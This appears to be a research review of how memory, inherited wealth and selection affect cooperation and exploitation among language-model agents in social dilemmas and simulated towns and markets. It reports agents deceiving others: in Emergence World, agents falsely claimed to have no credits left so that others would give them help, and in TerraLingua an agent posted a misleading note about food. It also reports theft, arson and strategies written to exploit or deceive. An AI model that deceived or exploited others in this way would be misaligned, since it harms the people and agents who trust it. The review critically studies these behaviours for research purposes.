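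The experimenter could then vary how much of the past carries over. *Diversity of reproduction time scale promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma games* (2009) does this with a number *a* between 0 and 1, where fitness is *a* times the previous generation's fitness plus (1 − *a*) times the current payoff. The influence of a single large gain halves every generation if *a* is 0.5, but only every six to seven generations if *a* is 0.9. Agents could also choose how much to leave to their copies. *The evolution of wealth transmission in human populations* (Augustins, Etienne and colleagues, 2014) models human families in which the rule for passing on wealth itself evolves.

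Inheritance should help cheats most in runs that begin with many agents that never retaliate, because cheats build up their savings while such agents are still common. If inheritance helped cheats just as much in a population of tit-for-tat players, early exploitation could not be the explanation, and the experimenter would have to look for another way cheats were making money.

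## Does lasting memory restrain exploitation?

Honest agents defend themselves mainly by remembering who cheated them. A clean test of inherited wealth requires erasing every memory each week, which removes this defense. Letting agents keep their notes could help restrain exploiters, but a long memory adds less in theory than one might expect, and some language models cooperate less the more they remember.

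### What a longer memory adds in theory

Tit-for-tat needs to remember only one round. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out what players can achieve if they remember a partner's last n moves. The simplest such player just counts the defections among those moves. In a long donation game, it makes cooperation its partner's best reply if it always cooperates when the record is clean and, after k defections, cooperates with a probability of at most

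1 − (k/n)(c/b)

If b = 3 and c = 1, a player with a one-round memory can forgive a defection two times out of three, as in generous tit-for-tat. Its partner saves 1 by defecting, then has a one-in-three chance of losing a benefit of 3, which is an expected loss of 1. A player with a ten-round memory can forgive a single defection 29 times out of 30, but the defection stays on record for ten rounds and lowers the partner's expected payoff by 0.1 in each. The total is again 1, so the longer memory only spreads the same punishment over more rounds. This is a disadvantage in short relationships, because the pair may separate before the record clears. If there is a 90% chance of another round, the expected punishment is 0.9 with the one-round memory but only about 0.59 with the ten-round memory.

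A longer memory is more useful to a player that tracks the order of events. With a two-round memory and the same payoffs, a player can cooperate up to five times out of six, on average, when its partner has defected once. A player that only counts defections must treat all such partners alike. One that tracks the order can always forgive a partner that defected and then cooperated, and be stricter with one that has just defected. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated populations that began with constant defectors and whose players remembered one to three rounds. Longer memories noticeably increased cooperation only when players tracked the order. In the market of 100 agents, a dated log of swaps would therefore probably be more useful than a tally of how often each partner has cheated.

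A long memory helps a cheat little within a single relationship, but it is more useful for choosing victims. If the cheat's partner reacts only to the last n moves, the cheat can do no better against that partner by remembering more than those n moves.

Memory also has little effect if the same agents rarely meet again. If each agent makes only one swap a week, most memories of being exploited would never affect anyone unless agents shared their records.

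### How language models use their memories

*How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) lists models in which longer memory supports cooperation, models in which it traps agents in mutual punishment, and models in which an intermediate length works best. All of these models fix in advance how agents respond to what they remember. A language model reads its history as text and must interpret it, so Hishiki and colleagues tested how one would behave.

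They placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space, a setting called the Social Particle Swarm. At each of 500 steps, an agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate with everyone nearby in a prisoner's dilemma. Its instructions were to maximize its cumulative payoff. On average, half of the agents started as defectors, and the program flipped 3% of choices at random. In the main runs, each agent also received scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism.

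| Past meetings remembered per neighbor | Cooperation, with personalities | Cooperation, without personalities | Tone of remarks about the past, with personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% | +0.60 |
| 1 | 26% | 83% | +0.06 |
| 2 | 14% | 75% | −0.02 |
| 3 | 8% | 51% | −0.24 |

With no memory, the agents gathered in large cooperative clusters. When they remembered one meeting, clusters formed and collapsed repeatedly, and when they remembered three, the agents scattered and nearly all defected. The effect was much weaker when the agents had no personalities, probably because no agent had traits that made it especially distrustful.

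The last column comes from the short explanations agents gave for their choices. Hishiki and colleagues used a program to rate the emotional tone, from −1 to +1, of sentences that mentioned the past. The tone became more negative as memory grew, even in the first 30 steps, and they conclude that the model itself tends to interpret longer memories negatively. The figures from those first steps don't quite establish this. Half of the agents began as defectors, so a longer history contained more real defections from the start, and an agent that described them accurately would also sound negative.

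Exploitation requires a defector to meet a cooperator, so it does not always rise when cooperation falls. If the agents had mixed at random, the share of meetings between a cooperator and a defector would have been about 18% without memory, 38% with one remembered meeting, 24% with two and 14% with three. The agents clustered, so the true shares were different, but the pattern suggests that a little memory can increase exploitation by breaking up cooperation. More memory can then reduce exploitation, but only because few cooperators are left to exploit, not because they are better protected.

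In a broader test, *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds in four social dilemmas, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, cooperation stayed at 95% or above. The effect was mildest in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly with any history from 1 to 80 rounds. The worst case was GPT-OSS-20B, whose cooperation rate fell from 92% with 2 rounds of history to 21% with 80.

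The two studies seem to conflict about agents with no memory, but their agents had different information. In the prisoner's dilemma, Liu and colleagues' models cooperated 3% to 82% of the time without any history, and at least 99% of the time with one round. Hishiki and colleagues' agents could always see what their neighbors were currently playing, so even those with "zero" memory knew each neighbor's last move and could have played tit-for-tat. Both results are therefore consistent with the theory that one round of information is enough for cooperation. The theory doesn't predict the later decline, because a well-designed strategy can use a longer record without becoming harsher.

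Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the history or its content caused the decline by replacing 78 of 80 rounds in a trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. The text stayed equally long, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so old defections seem to be the main problem. As the record grew, the models' reasoning contained fewer words about trust and future benefits but about as many words such as "betray" and "risk", which suggests that the models didn't become much more suspicious.

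Training can make models with long memories more cooperative. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of long-term reasoning, all from one game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and it also rose in the three other games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and the model was playing copies of itself, so the results can't show whether it had learned to reciprocate or to cooperate with everyone, which would leave it open to exploitation.

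The result most relevant to exploitation comes from games between agents with different memory lengths. When one copy of Llama-4-Scout could see 2 rounds and the other 80, the one with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less in the trust game. Its partner kept trying to cooperate and probably earned less. But both agents can do worse when both have long memories. Gemma-3-12B's reward in the same game fell from 8.59 with 2 rounds of history to 5.19 with 80. Extortion strategies also do poorly against each other. If the pattern holds across models, selection might favor agents with long memories while they are rare and disfavor them once they are common. Neither study involved copying or deleting agents, so this remains a guess.

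### Fifteen days in Emergence World

In these games, agents see a list of past moves and choose between two options. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) uses a much richer setting, a simulated town with more than 40 locations and 120 tools. Each of its five worlds had ten agents and ran for 15 days. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

Every agent had three kinds of memory: a dated record of events and conversations, a diary summarizing its experiences, and a list of its relationships, each with a label such as ally or rival and a level of trust. Its energy fell constantly, and it died if the energy ran out. Recharging required credits. Each agent began with three and could earn more by describing its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also vote on new laws and on creating or removing agents, with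 a threshold of 70%.

Agents had tools for punching, stealing up to 10 credits and setting fire to buildings. The rules prohibited all three, but the program didn't block them. Victims and bystanders always learned who the thief was, so agents had the information and memory they needed to avoid thieves.

Akkil and colleagues report survival and the share of actions that broke these rules. Their employer, Emergence AI, published total crime counts in its post *Emergence World*.

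| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Share of actions that were violations | Crimes, according to the company's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 352 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents caused little trouble but didn't do what they needed to survive, and died within a week. Akkil and colleagues' counts are inconsistent. Their breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations in the mixed world, not 352, and they attribute 28 arsons to an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another.

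Memory didn't prevent crime in the Gemini world. All ten agents survived and could remember what the others had done, yet crimes still accumulated at a nearly constant rate. In the Grok world, memory may have helped to prolong feuds. On the first day, one agent punched another, the victim punched back, and about an hour later a third agent stole the victim's credits and received a threat in reply. Akkil and colleagues would have needed matching worlds without memory to measure its effect, because every world had the same three memory systems.

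The number of crimes is also a poor measure of exploitation. Of the 237 violations in the breakdown for the mixed world, only 24 were thefts, which transfer something from the victim to the offender. Most of the rest were punches, threats and arson, and some were retaliation. The passage of the instructions that called violence criminal also told agents that they could raise their "influence" by asserting dominance physically. Some roles encouraged conflict too, such as a "conflict mediator" whose task was to create it. These instructions were the same in every world, so they can't explain why the worlds differed, but they could easily have raised the number of crimes in all of them.

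The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Agents there told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in that world, against 7 in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world. They counted a message separately for each recipient, so the 18 come from only a few episodes. Still, an agent that gets credits this way exploits whoever gives them, and a count of punches and thefts does not include this kind of exploitation.

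### Did Claude agents learn coercion from the others?

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents that were peaceful on their own "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world. It suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. If this is right, exploitation could spread through a population even if no agents are copied.

The evidence is three actions by Kade, one of two Claude agents in the mixed world. Flora, which ran on Gemini, burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade broke no other rules in its 4,122 actions in the mixed world, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, broke none.

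All three actions targeted the agent that had attacked Kade, so they look more like reciprocity than exploitation. An agent that had absorbed the town's norms would presumably have stolen from others too. The comparison with the Claude world is also weak. The agent in Kade's role there took 1,826 actions without a violation, but an agent that broke rules at Kade's average rate in the mixed world would have about a 26% chance of doing the same. That calculation treats the three actions as independent, but they came from a single quarrel, which makes them even less informative than three separate incidents.

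The largest difference between the single-model and mixed worlds was in the opposite direction. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in the Grok-only world and 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a more law-abiding majority restrained them. This is plausible, but a feud also needs two sides that retaliate, and the mixed world had only three Grok agents. Grok agents also filled all ten roles in the Grok-only world, including Flora's and the conflict mediator's, which Gemini agents filled in the mixed world. A fairer test would compare the same model in the same role over several runs.

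Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say the general outcome was the same each time. But they report figures for only one representative run of each, so readers can't tell how much the numbers vary by chance. They present the results as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models. Emergence AI sells agent systems and concludes in its post that future AI needs formally verified safety architectures, so it may benefit commercially from findings that make ordinary agents look unsafe. It has, however, released the prompts and logs.

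Even with more runs, the study couldn't show that selection favors exploiters. Some agents died sooner than others, but no world gained a new agent, so a successful strategy couldn't multiply. Changes in an agent's behavior were therefore learning or behavioral drift, though changes in the town as a whole could also come from deaths. Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then leveled off, which Akkil and colleagues think might reflect growing restraint. But according to the company's post, it leveled off when seven agents had died, and losing frequent offenders can reduce a town's crime even if the remaining agents don't change. For example, the town voted to remove Mira, which had committed more violations than any agent except Flora, and Mira cast the deciding vote itself.

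### Has anyone combined memory, wealth and selection?

To answer the original question, researchers would need to study language-model agents that pass on both memories and resources over many generations, with some agents leaving more copies than others. No published study seems to combine all these conditions, although several come close.

In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents with lasting memories and limited budgets ran for about twelve weeks with access to the internet and payments. That is long enough to see individual agents change, but six agents are far too few to study selection.

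*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did include selection. Its agents were simulated hunter-gatherers that remembered each other, stored health points, could rob one another and passed their moral type on to their children. Each run started with two agents of each of four moral types. After 80 steps, agents that cared about everyone survived in 12 of 20 runs, those that cared about fellow reciprocators in 10, those that cared only about family in 8, and selfish agents in 4.

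Selfish lineages may have died out mainly because they neglected their children, rather than because other agents remembered how they had behaved. Children started with very little health and usually needed food from their parents, and Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as parents that don't provide any. Removing the memory module made agents act less consistently with their assigned type, but Zhou and colleagues don't report whether it changed which types survived. The simulation also had no mutation, and its 80 steps allowed only a few generations.

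*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closest. Its agents lived on a grid for at most 100 steps each, and runs lasted up to 3,000 steps, long enough for at least 30 generations. Agents could store energy, give it away or take it from others. A parent chose how much energy to give its offspring, which also inherited slightly altered versions of the parent's personality scores, including those for honesty and dominance. Agents could leave written notes on the grid that remained after they died. Offspring could read any notes they found but apparently didn't inherit their parents' private memories.

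More private memory didn't help these populations. They lasted 755 steps on average when agents could see the last 20 steps, compared with 1,671 when agents saw only the current step and a short note to themselves. When agents couldn't read existing shared notes, they were less altruistic and more aggressive, but their populations lasted longer, 2,251 steps on average. Each condition had only five runs. One agent tried to exploit others with a public note warning that food was scarce in the south. Its private reasoning shows that it hoped to keep others away and have a clear path to the food. A false note like this can keep misleading agents after its author dies.

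*TerraLingua* mainly reports how long populations lasted and what they wrote, not whether honest or dominant agents left more offspring. Its data are public, so anyone could calculate the Price equation's covariance between each trait and number of offspring. A negative covariance for honesty would be the first evidence of this kind that selection favored dishonest agents in a population with stored energy and lasting records.

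Inherited private memory would still need a separate experiment, because it could change how reciprocity works. Suppose the market's script makes three copies of an agent that B once cheated, and each copy inherits the note about it. Four agents may now refuse to help B, so B could lose far more from cheating once than it gained. But B could lose just as much if the agent had mistaken an accidental bad delivery for cheating.

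An experimenter could run the market with inherited notes and with blank ones, choosing parents by balance in some runs and by lottery in others. The experimenter should count both one-sided swaps and swaps in which both sides deliver good data. If inherited notes reduced both, memory would have limited exploitation only by limiting honest trade as well.

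## What selection does to language models in social dilemmas

The market with inherited notes is still hypothetical, but researchers have copied language-model agents according to their payoffs in simpler games. Cooperative agents usually did well in repeated games between two agents and badly in large anonymous groups. Much of the difference seems to come from whether a cheated agent can stop helping the particular agent that cheated it.

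### Ten generations of a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 12 agents played a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, one agent in each pair chose how much to give, and the other received twice that amount. If every agent always gave everything, average holdings would reach 30,720 units after 12 rounds.

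No two agents met twice, so direct reciprocity was impossible. A donor could see only how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the recipient's partner in that turn had given before that, and the same information one step further back. Cooperation therefore depended on indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others.

The richest six agents survived each generation. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores as advice and used them to write their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

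Cooperation rose only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only in three of its five runs. It did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its holdings on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs some minimum of initial generosity for cooperation to grow. This would fit the theory of tit-for-tat, which can spread among defectors only if its share of the population starts above a threshold. But with five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the three most generous starts would be the three successes even if initial generosity had no effect.

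The models also differed when donors could punish recipients by paying to destroy twice as much of their holdings as the donor spent. Claude agents became richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

The rise in cooperation doesn't show that selection favored generosity. In the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out in six of the ten generations, and chance alone would produce six or more 38% of the time. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may have tended to make advice more generous when rewriting it, and GPT-4o less so. This would be mutation bias, which belongs to the second term of the Price equation, not the first. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge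 that they didn't rule it out.

Agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for selection. In their market experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues dealt with both problems by adding a control without selection and not telling agents the rules.

### Strategies written in advance

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoided mutation bias by having models write every strategy before selection began. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain English, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three prompts. One was a direct request, one had the model criticize and rewrite its first answer, and one disguised the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation.

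Each of the 12 players in a population had one of the three attitudes. Every player played every other for 1,000 rounds, using a program drawn at random from its attitude's set for each match. The simulation then copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and replaced a randomly selected player with the copy. It repeated this until only one attitude was left. A copy inherited only an attitude, and the programs never changed.

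Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A follow-up paper, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table gives the lowest and highest shares, across models and prompts, of runs that ended with only aggressive players. In the runs with mistakes, players made the opposite of their intended move 10% of the time.

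| Starting population | Expected by chance | Two models from 2025 study | Four newer Western models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no mistakes | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| Equal shares, with mistakes | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| Eight of 12 aggressive, no mistakes | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| Eight of 12 aggressive, with mistakes | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

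Without mistakes, aggression did worse than chance in all but one case. It failed for the same reason as extortion, which can beat individual opponents but does poorly in a population. With the direct prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive players earned 2.09 per round against cooperative players, who earned 1.55. But cooperative players earned 3.00 when paired with each other, and aggressive players earned only 1.81. Most of the aggression was failed exploitation, since the aggressive players would have earned more by cooperating.

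These payoffs also explain why 66% of ChatGPT-4o's populations became fully aggressive when eight of the 12 players started that way. In that starting population, the average payoffs from a player's 11 matches add up to 21.37 for an aggressive player and 21.38 for a cooperative one. Selection therefore favors almost neither type at first, and aggression takes over about as often as chance predicts. With Claude, aggressive players got 16.6 and cooperative players got 20.2, and only 36% of populations became aggressive.

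Zúñiga Bolívar reports that, for the newer Western models, ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt kept a cooperative bias. (The count was nine in the first version of the paper, because two sets of Gemini strategies were incomplete.) When the attitudes started with equal shares and no agent made mistakes, all-cooperative populations were the most common outcome in those ten combinations, and neutral populations were the most common in the other two.

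This count is less informative than it sounds, because cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically. In *Not a Monolith*, the count rose from six of 12 to nine after a different model turned a tenth of the strategies into code, and every change was a swap between cooperative and neutral. The share of aggressive outcomes is a better measure, and it moved by no more than four percentage points. Cooperation also has an advantage because strategies with two of the three attitudes mostly cooperate, so a population with equal shares of each attitude is already two-thirds cooperators.

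Mistakes increased the share of aggressive outcomes in all 30 combinations of model and prompt that started with equal shares. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, mistakes pushed aggression above its expected 67% in nine of the 24 newer combinations. (Zúñiga Bolívar counts eight, but the corrected results for Gemini 3.1 Pro add a ninth.) Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes help aggressive players because a partner can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. Mistakes also damage cooperation directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative players earned 2.99 per round from each other without mistakes and 2.07 with them. In theory, win-stay-lose-shift can benefit from mistakes, but the models mostly wrote strategies closer to tit-for-tat.

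Asking models to criticize and rewrite their strategies usually helped aggressive strategies too. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of equal-start populations that became aggressive rose from 2% with the direct prompt to 23% with the rewriting prompt. The rewritten strategies seem to have done better by cooperating more, since they earned 2.82 per round against cooperative partners instead of 1.89. With the direct prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, earned about 1 per round against every partner, and took over only 1% of the populations. An operator who screens only for agents that always defect could therefore miss the exploiters most likely to spread.

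### The winner depends on the game

With 1,000 rounds per match, a cheated player has plenty of time to retaliate. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied how long matches were likely to last and let models choose each move. Their main tournaments had 24 agents, with two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every match had a fixed probability of ending after each round, and the models were told this probability. Strategies with above-average scores gained copies over five phases.

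When the chance of ending was 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from two agents to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and was extinct by the third phase. By the end, the other eight survivors all played suspicious tit-for-tat, which also starts by defecting, and none of the cooperators that Gemini could exploit were left.

When each round had only a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated in 85% of its moves and still had two agents at the end, while GPT-4o mini grew from two to three. Theory predicts more cooperation in the long matches, because tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in this game only if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. That chance was 1/4 in the short matches and 9/10 in the long ones. Gemini could adjust because its prompt included the probability, so selection multiplied a model that had already adapted.

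When the chance of ending was 25%, the population with these two models did not change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between different kinds of strategies, but their rounding rule probably contributed. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. Smaller advantages disappear at each phase instead of accumulating. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

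Even when agents meet repeatedly, different games can favor different types. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents wrote programs that could read each other's code. All the agents used Kimi K2, but some were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten times, and agents could rewrite their programs after seeing their opponent's previous one.

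Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of only cooperative or only deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mix would determine which type prevailed. They also tried the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. Each player is assigned a color, gains one point for collecting any coin, and loses two points when the other player takes a coin of the assigned color. In this game, the plain payoff maximizers eliminated both other types.

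The paper suggests that cooperative agents did well in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to program, whereas the Coin Game requires harder spatial reasoning. Telling agents to deceive did not in itself give them an advantage, and deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. No agents reproduced in this study. Instead, an equation extends the payoffs from two-player matches to whole populations, and this assumes that agents wouldn't behave differently as the population changed.

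### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

Every game so far involved pairs. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups and found the strongest evidence that selection can favor selfish language-model agents. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each user had a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude (collective or selfish). For each game, each model had already written 512 strategies per attitude and turned them into code.

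The assistants played one of three games for 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all players.
- In the collective risk game, each player again keeps or contributes one unit. Everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. Each player harvests either with restraint or twice as much.

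Players were anonymous and couldn't communicate. After each round they learned how many others had cooperated, but not which ones. Each generation then had four steps:

1. The simulation put users into random groups of a fixed size until everyone had played four games.
2. Each user looked at one other user at random and copied that user's setup with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Here Δ is the other user's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of selection.
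3. Each user's model and attitude each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random.
4. Anyone whose setup had changed drew a new strategy from the matching set.

With β = 1, users copy an equally successful peer half of the time, and a peer with the largest possible advantage 73% of the time. Users learn by copying, and this selects among the setups because users drop some and adopt others. Willis and colleagues did 100 runs of 2,000 generations for each game and group size. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare efficiency is 0% at the lowest total payoff a group could get and 100% at the highest.

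| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish setups dominated all three games. Efficiency in the collective risk game was 23%, which isn't a partial success because it would be about 24% if nobody contributed. Efficiency is above zero without any contributions because welfare is lowest when 31 of the 64 players contribute and just miss the target, giving up their units for nothing.

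Random changes of attitude go equally often in both directions, so without selection about half of the users would be collective. In groups of 4, collective users ended up above half only in the common-pool game. They ended up below half in the public goods and collective risk games, so selection still worked against the collective attitude there, though less strongly.

A selfish prompt also doesn't always produce an exploiter. In the common-pool game with groups of 4, Gemini's selfish and collective setups each had over 40% of the users, and welfare was close to its maximum. When Willis and colleagues increased β to 4, Gemini's selfish setup rose to 87% of users and welfare to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies preserved the stock in small groups but not in large ones, where even groups made up entirely of its collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare.

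### Why group size matters

A large group makes cooperation less rewarding for each member. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back 2/n of each unit in a group of n. This is half a unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Similar calculations for the other two games give the following figures:

| Effect of one player's choice | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: net loss from contributing one unit | 0.50 | 0.97 |
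| Collective risk: chance that one contribution is decisive, if each other player contributes half the time | 37.5% | 10% |
| Common pool: gain from always harvesting the larger amount, if all others always show restraint | 15% | 97% |

In the common-pool game, a greedy player among 4 soon reduces the stock it depends on. A greedy player among 64 hardly affects the stock, so it takes nearly twice as much throughout the game.

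Retaliation also becomes less useful. Suppose three members of a group of 4 contribute to the public good only if everyone else did so in the previous round. If the fourth always contributes, it earns 2 per round, or 40 over 20 rounds. If it never contributes, it earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 21.5 in total. Retaliation works here because the three stop contributing before the free rider gains much.

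In a group of 64, this strict rule ends cooperation as soon as one member defects. If 10% of users are free riders, about 66% of random groups of 4 have no free riders, compared with only about 0.1% of groups of 64. A more tolerant rule avoids the collapse but lets a free rider profit. If the other 63 members keep contributing as long as half of the group does, the free rider earns 2.97 per round and each contributor earns 1.97. Because players are anonymous, the contributors can't punish the free rider without also punishing each other.

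Willis and colleagues think that group selection probably explains why cooperation did better in small groups. By chance, some groups of 4 contain only collective agents, and these can earn so much that other users copy them. But chance grouping alone isn't enough, because an agent that always contributes and one that never does face the same mix of partners on average, so the first earns 0.5 less per round in groups of 4. Willis and colleagues also raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which should average out lucky groupings, and the results hardly changed. Group selection can therefore explain the result only if agents use conditional strategies, so that contributing can keep others contributing.

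Small groups don't guarantee cooperation either. At β = 4, the share of collective users in the public goods game fell to 18% in groups of 4, and welfare efficiency fell to 49%. In groups of 64, welfare efficiency was 1%. An operator's script that copies only the most successful agents may be closer to β = 4 than to β = 1.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Who meets | What agents can respond to | What selection copies | What spread |
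|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Pairs that never meet again | The recipient's recent giving | Strategies and advice, which new agents rewrite | Generosity, in three of five Claude runs |
| Willis and colleagues (2025) | Pairs, for 1,000 rounds | The partner's past moves | An attitude | Mostly cooperative or neutral attitudes |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Pairs, for about 1 to 10 rounds on average | The partner's past moves | A model or classic strategy | Defectors in short matches, a mixture in longer ones |
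| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Pairs, with ten chances to write a program | The partner's code and past play | An instruction | Different types in different games |
| Willis and colleagues (2026) | Groups of 4 or 64, for 20 rounds | The number of cooperators | A model and an attitude | Selfish attitudes, especially in large groups |

The success of GPT-5.4 Mini's uncooperative strategies depended on the setting. In the prisoner's dilemma with the direct prompt, its aggressive strategies cooperated in less than 3% of moves, earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones and took over only 2% of the populations that started with equal shares of each. Its selfish strategies in the public goods game were nearly as uncooperative, contributing in about 9% of the situations that Willis and colleagues tested, but in groups of 64 they ended up with 65% of all users. Players in pairs could respond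 to defection by withdrawing their help from the defector, which was not possible in the large groups.

When Willis and colleagues increased the group size from 4 to 64, welfare efficiency in the public goods game fell from 65% to 4%, even though they kept the same 512 users and the same imitation rule. A change in the selection rule or population size therefore isn't needed to explain the collapse, though Zúñiga Bolívar asks whether either might explain the conflict with the 2026 results. The role of anonymity is less certain, because Willis and colleagues didn't test large groups in which players could see who had defected. Contracts, mediators or networks that limit who meets whom might also change the outcome, and *CoopEval* (2026) tests some such mechanisms on mixed populations of models.

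The market of 100 agents contains both kinds of dilemma. A swap involves two agents that can recognize each other, so honest traders should do well if the same partners meet often enough. The shared file of data checks is a public good for all 100. If nobody can see who did the checks, selection could remove the checkers while keeping swaps honest. An operator who looked only at the swaps would miss the exploitation.

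### What these populations could not evolve

Willis and colleagues, in both studies, and Zúñiga Bolívar used fixed sets of strategies. These programs can react to what happens in a game, but nobody rewrites them between generations. Selection can therefore make an existing attitude more common, but it can't produce a new way to cheat or a new defense against cheating, so these populations could never have the arms races seen in Avida. Vallinder and Hughes did let strategies change, but this left them unable to tell whether selection or rewriting caused the change.

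The attitudes are artificial too, because the researchers told some agents to be selfish or aggressive. The experiments therefore show which written instructions spread, but not whether an ordinary instruction, such as "trade on my behalf", would drift towards selfishness. The assigned labels were also imprecise. In the common-pool game, all three models responded to the word "collective" with strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those they wrote for words such as "altruistic". The users were simple as well, since they cared only about payoffs and could switch models for free.

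The 2026 study of groups used small models with low reasoning effort to keep down the cost of writing 9,216 strategies. More capable models might write better rules for cooperating in a large group, but also better exploiters. Zúñiga Bolívar's results hint at the second possibility. With the rewriting prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies earned 93% as much as its cooperative ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's earned 91%, but GPT-5.4 Mini's earned only 58%. With the direct prompt, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned only 61%, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference.

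## What selection does to agents competing in markets

Pilgrim and colleagues tested how selection changes prompts that start from an ordinary instruction instead of an assigned attitude. Every prompt in their simulated market descended from a two-sentence instruction to act as an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and submit answers with a tool. After 25 rounds, the agents got either nearly every question right or nine out of ten wrong, depending on what the market charged for.

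### Two markets for arithmetic

Each population had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round, they all answered the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer. The other did not fine mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote.

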